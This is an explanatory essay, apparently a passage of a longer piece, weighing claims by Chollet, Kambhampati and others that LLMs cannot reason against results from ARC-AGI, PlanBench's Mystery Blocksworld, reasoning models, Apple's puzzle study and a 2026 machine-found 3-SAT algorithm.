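In 2024 Chollet and others launched ARC Prize, a competition with a target score of 85 percent. The best score on the private tasks was then 33 percent (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). Chollet argued in interviews at the time that LLMs do badly on ARC because they are "basically frozen at inference time", meaning they learn nothing new while answering.

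Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed and spent about six days building a system around GPT-4o, an LLM that OpenAI had released before o1. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes how he gave the model each puzzle as an image and as text, along with handwritten worked examples, and asked it to reason about the rule and then write a Python program that applied it. The model wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's software ran them on the example grids, picked the 12 most promising, showed the model what each had produced and asked for corrections, which yielded about 3,000 more. The software then submitted up to three answers, chosen by majority vote among the programs that got every example right. The vote was useful because a program can fit the examples and still have the wrong rule, just as the colour rule above fit two examples but was wrong.

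The system solved 50 percent of a random sample of 100 public test puzzles, with a standard error of five percentage points. Without the corrections it solved 37 percent. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. On the easier training puzzles it reached 72 percent, compared with 85 percent for people recruited online.

Greenblatt had to qualify the "SoTA" ("state of the art") in the title, because an older method that scored 34 percent on the private tasks had scored about 52 percent on the public ones, roughly level with his system. Memorised answers probably don't explain much of his result, although the public puzzles were online and GPT-4o could have been trained on them. ARC Prize later reported 43 percent for a version with 2,048 programs per task, and its leaderboard uses tasks that are not posted online.

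Greenblatt argued that anyone who accepts the result has to reject one of three claims: that a score of 50 percent on ARC requires some learning on each problem, that picking from a few thousand programs does not count as that learning, or that LLMs never learn while answering. He rejected the third. Chollet replied that the system was a hybrid, in which an LLM guides a search through possible programs and ordinary software checks them. Chollet had already been recommending that approach.

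Both men are partly right. Choosing one program out of 8,000 adds at most 13 bits of information, since 2^13 is 8,192, and specifying a working ten-line program takes far more. Some of the remaining information is ordinary Python, but randomly chosen Python programs would almost never fit the examples, so the model must have gotten a good deal of it from each puzzle. Greenblatt therefore has the stronger case on whether LLMs learn anything from their prompts. But GPT-4o on its own scored far below 50 percent. To reach that score, it needed a Python interpreter, thousands of attempts and a person who knew what ARC puzzles look like.

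### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, cares less about whether a model's answer is novel than about whether anyone has good reason to trust it. Tim Scarfe, not Duggar, interviewed him for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. Subbarao Kambhampati* (2024), released on 29 July. The full title adds "LLMs don't reason, they memorize", which oversimplifies his view.

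He calls LLMs "n-gram models on steroids", much larger relatives of the 4-gram table in Schuurmans and colleagues' proof. A table with counts for every possible context would be far too large for a network to store, so training has to compress it. The compressed version treats similar sequences alike, so the model can continue a text nobody has written before, which a plain table of counts could not do.

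Kambhampati calls what LLMs do approximate retrieval. A database returns either a stored record or no result, while an LLM always produces a plausible continuation, and nothing in the process checks whether it is true. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he describes LLMs as "giant non-veridical memories", and in the abstract of a talk on the same question, he wrote that they can answer all sorts of queries "with nary a guarantee".

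This is a fair description of how LLMs generate text, but it is an incomplete argument that they cannot reason, because it doesn't limit what the compressed function can compute. Training might compress many worked additions into a rough blend of similar-looking sums, or into the method for adding. We can't tell which from correct answers alone. Similarly, a job candidate who explains that manhole covers are round so that they can't fall down the hole may have worked it out, or may have read it in a book of interview questions. Kambhampati's group needed a problem it could change in a way that would hurt recall without changing the reasoning required.

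### Blocksworld under other names

The best-known problems in the group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), come from Blocksworld, an old test case in AI planning. The planner has to rearrange blocks on a table into given stacks. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can't move a block that has another on top.

Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to stack A on B and B on C. A hasty planner takes C off A and puts A on B. That achieves half the goal, but B still has to go on C and is now under A, so the planner must undo the move. A correct plan takes C off A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

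The renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, has exactly the same rules with unrelated words for the actions and conditions:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The prompt gives the rules for when each action is allowed and what it changes, so a solver that works from the rules has all the information it needs. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solves all 600 problems under either set of names. A model that relies on the many texts about stacking blocks loses its cues when the names change.

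The problems in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) had at most five blocks, and most could be solved in eight steps or fewer, but GPT-3 still did poorly. In a preliminary test with people, 70 percent found the shortest plan.

In a later paper with the same main title, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced valid plans for about 34 percent of the ordinary problems and about 4 percent of the renamed ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that by September 2024 the best conventional LLM solved 62.6 percent of the ordinary problems, but no conventional LLM reached 5 percent on the renamed set. The group took this as support for its view that approximate retrieval alone can't solve planning in general. OpenAI's o1 did much better on the renamed problems.

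A drop this large is strong evidence that those models depended on familiar wording. It is weaker evidence that they did no reasoning at all, since people also find it harder to follow rules in which "feast" means lifting a block. GPT-4's score rose only slightly when the group gave it a dictionary for translating between the two versions. If vocabulary were the only difficulty, the dictionary should have removed most of it.

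Some of the failures on the ordinary version came from how the group posed the problems. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that models often misread the starting position in PlanBench's original prompt, so in its experiments the model restated the position in a short form before planning. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that prompts with a single example need careful wording, while prompts with many examples are more robust. But in that paper's tests with 8 to 20 blocks, success still fell as the number of blocks rose. Better prompts evidently showed that the models could plan better than the original scores suggested, but did not give them a method that worked regardless of the number of blocks.

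### Adding a verifier

Kambhampati's remedy, which he calls LLM-Modulo, is to let the LLM propose plans and have a separate program check them. If a plan fails, the checker reports the faulty step and the LLM tries again. Only a plan that passes goes to the user. He thinks the checker has to be outside the model because LLMs are no more reliable at criticising plans than at making them.

Making several attempts can greatly raise the chance of getting a valid plan. A model that is right on 34 percent of independent attempts will produce at least one valid plan in ten attempts about 98 percent of the time. At 4 percent, the chance is only about a third. These figures are optimistic because real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes on a given problem.

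The guarantee in Kambhampati's arrangement depends on how completely the checker can test an answer. In Blocksworld, a program can follow a plan step by step and check whether it reaches the goal. Greenblatt's system had the same basic design, but its checker could only test programs against the example grids, and passing those didn't ensure the right answer on the test grid. Nobody has a complete checker for a business strategy or a historical explanation, so Kambhampati's arrangement can't offer the guarantee he wants there.

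Liron Shapira replied on Doom Debates on 28 November 2024, in an episode of about three hours titled *Liron Reacts to Subbarao Kambhampati on Machine Learning Street Talk*. According to the chapter list, he spent 26 minutes on the difference between reasoning and approximate retrieval, ten on the manhole question and 28 on stacking blocks. A chapter on PlanBench and predictions about future models followed.

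He also spent 17 minutes on the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The cipher allows a test much like Mystery Blocksworld. A shift of 13 is common online and most other shifts are rare, but the method is the same for all of them. A model that can decode only the common shift has probably learned the examples rather than the method. Shapira replied four months after the interview, when o1 had already been released, so he could use results that Kambhampati did not have in July.

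### How the three doubts differ

Duggar's objection is about which procedures a machine can carry out. Chollet's is about whether it can adapt to a task unlike those it has encountered, and Kambhampati's is about whether anything guarantees that its answers are correct. A system can meet the standard implied by one objection and fail the standard implied by another.

Fast Downward meets Kambhampati's standard, because it finds its plans by search and solves every problem in the PlanBench set whatever names are used. Like an LLM, it runs on a computer with finite memory. By Chollet's standard it shows almost no intelligence, because its programmers supplied the method and it learns nothing from one problem to the next. A child solving the small grid task, by contrast, adapts quickly from three examples but can't guarantee a correct answer, and may well get the next one wrong.

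For the same reason, evidence against one man's claim doesn't necessarily count against the other two. Greenblatt's result casts doubt on Chollet's statement that LLMs learn nothing while answering. It hardly affects Kambhampati's position, since he recommends adding a checker, and it doesn't answer Duggar, because a conventional computer ran the programs. A high score on Mystery Blocksworld would weaken Kambhampati's evidence for approximate retrieval, but it wouldn't show how much training the model had needed, which is what Chollet wants to know.

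## How have these claims fared as reasoning models improved?

Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview within about a week of its release. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the model solved 97.8 percent of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems. It solved 52.8 percent of the problems on Mystery Blocksworld, where no conventional LLM had reached 5 percent.

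Those made-up names might have appeared in o1-preview's training data, so the group replaced them with random strings of characters. The score fell to 37.3 percent, or 224 correct plans. Earlier LLMs had scored zero on problems like these. Familiar wording can't explain the correct plans, so o1-preview must have been working from the rules at least some of the time, though the strange names still lowered its score a great deal.

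The model's success rate fell further on longer problems. It solved 23.6 percent of 110 ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which take at least 20 to 40 steps, and most of those it solved were the shorter ones. Independent errors at a constant rate per step would not explain this drop. Every problem in the original set took at least two steps, so a success rate of 97.8 percent implies a risk of at most 1.1 percent per step. At that rate, the model would still have solved about 64 percent of 40-step problems. Either its errors became more frequent as the problems grew, or it reached a limit on the length of its reasoning. The group suspected that OpenAI had capped the preview's chain of thought, because its length levelled off on harder problems.

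The group also made 100 problems impossible by adding a goal that no plan could satisfy. The model correctly labelled 27 as impossible and wrote a full but invalid plan for another 54. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, the conventional planner, took about a quarter of a second per problem.

All of this describes a preview model from September 2024. The more recent evidence on planning comes from other tests, mainly the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

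### Kambhampati's changing view

The o1 results led Kambhampati's group to change how it described the models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) calls earlier LLMs approximate retrievers but says that o1 "seems to have been trained to be an approximate reasoner". The group still wanted an outside checker to verify plans, and proposed using reasoning models as better but still fallible plan generators.

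Machine Learning Street Talk released Tim Scarfe's interview with Kambhampati about o1 on 23 January 2025. According to the show notes, they discussed the idea that OpenAI had trained o1 somewhat as Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves. The notes also mention "fractal intelligence", Kambhampati's term for how models work brilliantly on some problems and fail unpredictably on others, which is a milder criticism than saying that they only retrieve.

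By 2026 he had partly returned to his earlier view. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he says that reasoning models are LLMs with more specific training and "no extra magic". His working hypothesis is again approximate retrieval, which he now places between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. In this view, the chain of thought fills the context window with text that makes a good answer more likely, as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory.

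His group's 2025 experiments give this some support. When they swapped the correct chains of thought used with a model for incorrect or irrelevant ones, its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model they trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. Quanta Magazine also describes a study in which researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps in several open models' chains had minimal effect on the answer.

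These are good reasons not to treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. They are weaker reasons to conclude that the model did not reason, because the useful computation may happen inside the network and barely show in the text. People also give tidy explanations that don't match how they solved a problem.

In a 2024 paper, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. But a dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't pass on a partial result as "340" does in the multiplication of 17 by 24. Dots let the network do more computation in parallel, but they don't give it a longer series of steps in which each depends on the last. William Merrill, who coauthored that paper and, with Sabharwal, the theoretical results on chain of thought, told Quanta that nothing guarantees a meaningful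 chain. His theorems are about what the extra text makes possible, so they are compatible with the finding about dots.

### Chollet's puzzles

In February 2024 Chollet wrote that LLMs "work via memorization and interpolation", in a statement collected by software developer Simon Willison. That December, OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, within a compute limit of $10,000. With about 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 percent, above the competition's 85 percent target. GPT-4o on its own had scored 5 percent.

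On the 400 public tasks, the cheaper setting cost $6,677, or about $17 per task. Willison multiplied the total by 172 to estimate that the expensive setting cost more than $1.1 million, or nearly $2,900 per task. The extra computing raised the score on the semi-private tasks by about 12 percentage points, or 1.6 points for each doubling. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's public training tasks, so the format was not new to the model.

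Chollet conceded that o3's result was "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and showed an ability to adapt to new tasks, which the GPT models had lacked. In January 2025 he added that passing ARC-AGI-1 meant a system had "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems rather than only apply memorised skills. But he didn't consider o3 human-level general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy tasks.

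He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, with a second model steering the search. If so, its success would fit his long-standing recommendation to combine neural networks with search. Willison said he was no longer sure o3 counted as an LLM. If it doesn't, a sceptic could accept the result and keep the old claims about LLMs. Kambhampati's later view that reasoning models contain no extra magic would rule out that response, because the system that adapted would then be an LLM. *Francois Chollet* (2025), Chollet's interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, doesn't settle the matter, because he knew the o3 result when he recorded it but was not allowed to mention it.

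Chollet expected o3 to score below 30 percent on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computing. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids but makes the rules harder to find. Last year's winning competition entry scored 24.03 percent on the private tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this year's winner scored 91.25 percent and that four teams passed 85 percent. These entries are systems built for the contest, so their scores are weaker evidence about general-purpose LLMs than o3's were. But they are cheap, with a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. High cost per puzzle is therefore no longer a general objection to machine performance on ARC tasks.

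### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the worked examples with turn-based games. Earlier versions provided all the evidence at the start, but here the player has to gather it. The player gets no rules or stated goal, so it has to try actions to learn what they do, infer the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve every game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports scores under two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work.

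| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The test cost less to run when the model did more thinking, because it finished the games in fewer moves. On 96 percent of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's tests. It wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, with logical rules for how each game worked, and used them to plan. According to Faisal, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent with the adapter in December 2026.

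OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, its GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The company had an interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable, because a person playing the game also remembers their earlier thinking.

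These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot adapt to anything new. But they cover only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. The comparison with people counts actions inside the game but not what the model learned beforehand, which belongs under "priors + experience" in his formula. A model that needed far more training than a person's lifetime of experience could still use fewer actions than a person.

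High scores on visual puzzles also call for some caution. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of these puzzles by using what her study called "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Her study used earlier models and a different kind of test. Shortcuts seem a less likely explanation for winning an unfamiliar game in few moves, since the player has to predict the effects of its actions.

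GPT-6 Astra impressed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he treats Astra's symbolic notes as vindication. He thinks the main question is how robust the ability is, and expects Astra to do best in areas where software can check the answer. Chollet made a similar distinction six months before Astra. The notes to Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) list a chapter on the limits of LLMs in "non-verifiable domains", along with his plan to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs.

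### Apple's growing puzzles

In 2025 researchers at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which reported that reasoning models suffered "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles passed a certain difficulty. They used puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This design suits the question of whether models reason, because someone who has learned the method can apply it to a taller tower.

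Critics objected that the models had to write out every move. A tower of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 discs take 255 and 15 take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the answer for 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens. The models couldn't output that many, so even one that knew the method perfectly would fail. A second objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle with a boat for three. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers, so it is a mistake to score a failure on those cases as a failure of reasoning.

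Both objections are valid, but neither explains failures on small, solvable instances, such as a tower of 8 discs, which needs only a few thousand tokens. Quanta Magazine also mentions evidence that reasoning models can fail even when they have the right algorithm and enough computing budget to run it. Tal Linzen's laboratory at New York University published results similar to Apple's. Kambhampati interprets the collapse as an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow given its training.

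Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the Apple results were wrong and reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. OpenAI sells those models, so repeating Apple's experiment on current models would provide better evidence than his word. But his claim is plausible, and Kambhampati agrees that newer models have pushed the point of failure further out, though unevenly. More training should not move a fixed limit on reasoning, so this improvement is evidence against one.

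### A proof that nobody had stored

A model that scores well on puzzles may have seen them in training. This is much less of a concern with original mathematics, because a model can't retrieve an answer that nobody has written down. In October 2026 an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's model, found an algorithm that refuted one of the best-known conjectures in theoretical computer science.

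The conjecture is about 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Trying every assignment takes 2^n attempts, about a quadrillion for 50 variables. Better algorithms existed, but in the worst case they all still took time that grew like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no algorithm could avoid exponential time in the worst case (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

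Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that beats every such bound. The notation o(n) means that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. The square root of n is one example, though it isn't the bound in the paper. With 10,000 variables, that exponent would be 100. The algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting how many assignments meet all the conditions. It doesn't show that P equals NP, since a 2^o(n) bound can still grow faster than any polynomial, as 2 to the power of the square root of n does.

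According to Anthropic, the model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI has announced that an internal model produced a similar proof, which Anthropic describes as independent and concurrent. The proof also exists in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether the model's chain of thought was sound.

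Retrieval could hardly explain this result. The model could not have copied the algorithm from an obscure web page, because researchers had built a large body of work on the assumption that no such algorithm existed. Imitating that work would have led the model away from the algorithm.

Someone who holds that language models do approximate retrieval can reply that the model recombined known techniques. The paper's 92 references range from tensor networks to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Kambhampati describes reasoning models as "stitching together" a plausible result that something else can then verify. But mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, and the hard part is finding which ones fit together. If retrieval includes finding a new combination that solves a famous open problem, the term no longer usefully distinguishes it from reasoning.

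Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) proposed a compromise in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* that has a similar problem. They argued that LLMs do more than repeat likely text. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, although 11 is the far more common continuation. They explained this as extrapolation from training data, directed by the prompt, and held that LLMs could not apply what they had learned to a really new kind of problem. To prove them wrong, a test has to rule out both memory and such extrapolation. The 3-SAT result rules out memory of the answer, but if any use of earlier knowledge counts as extrapolation, it is hard to see what test could rule that out.

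Kambhampati's demand for a guarantee has held up better than his account of the mechanism. The website that hosts the 3-SAT paper labels it as mostly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts", which gives people good reason to want a proof checker. But models have not always needed one during the search. Bubeck told Quanta that OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in May 2026 without help from the proof checker Lean.

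### Easy questions

The same generation of models still makes mistakes on questions that most people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

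The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8 percent. Some of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89 percent of the time. But the lower number matters more to anyone who wants to hand over a long task without checking it. Weaker models did far worse, and the worst was consistent on fewer than one group in five.

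Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong in four attempts and the failure would look absurd. The questions are therefore not a fair sample of easy questions, and the scores don't measure how often a model fails at everyday tasks.

Most of the failures also don't concern reasoning in the sense that Duggar, Chollet or Kambhampati had in mind. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting mugs because the model can't see the steam, accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra thinking helped much less with these than with text. The remaining errors are more relevant, because they include lapses in following rules and constraints that the model can evidently follow on another try. They fit Kambhampati's complaint about unpredictable failure quite well, but not the idea that the model lacks the ability altogether, since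 each of the five best models got at least one right answer in every group.

### Duggar's argument since 2024

It is unclear whether Duggar has since revised or defended his position, so his 2024 statements may not reflect his current opinion. Machine Learning Street Talk has continued to cover the subject, with an episode on 1 July 2026 about the winning team in an ARC-AGI-3 contest and one on 26 October in which Kevin Hartnett discussed how mathematics had changed. The episode titles name guests but not hosts, so they are not evidence about Duggar either way.

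Duggar's argument is difficult to refute with a benchmark because every ARC-AGI-3 game and every proof is finite, like the pillar puzzle, so a large enough fixed memory could handle it. The results are evidence about how much the memory limit matters. Memory did matter on ARC-AGI-3, where the same Astra model went from 62.7 to 98.6 percent at maximum effort when the software around it preserved more of its work. But that limit was in the harness, and engineers removed it without retraining the model. Anyone who still holds that LLMs do not reason in the full sense, because their memory is fixed, now has to accept that refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't require that kind of reasoning.
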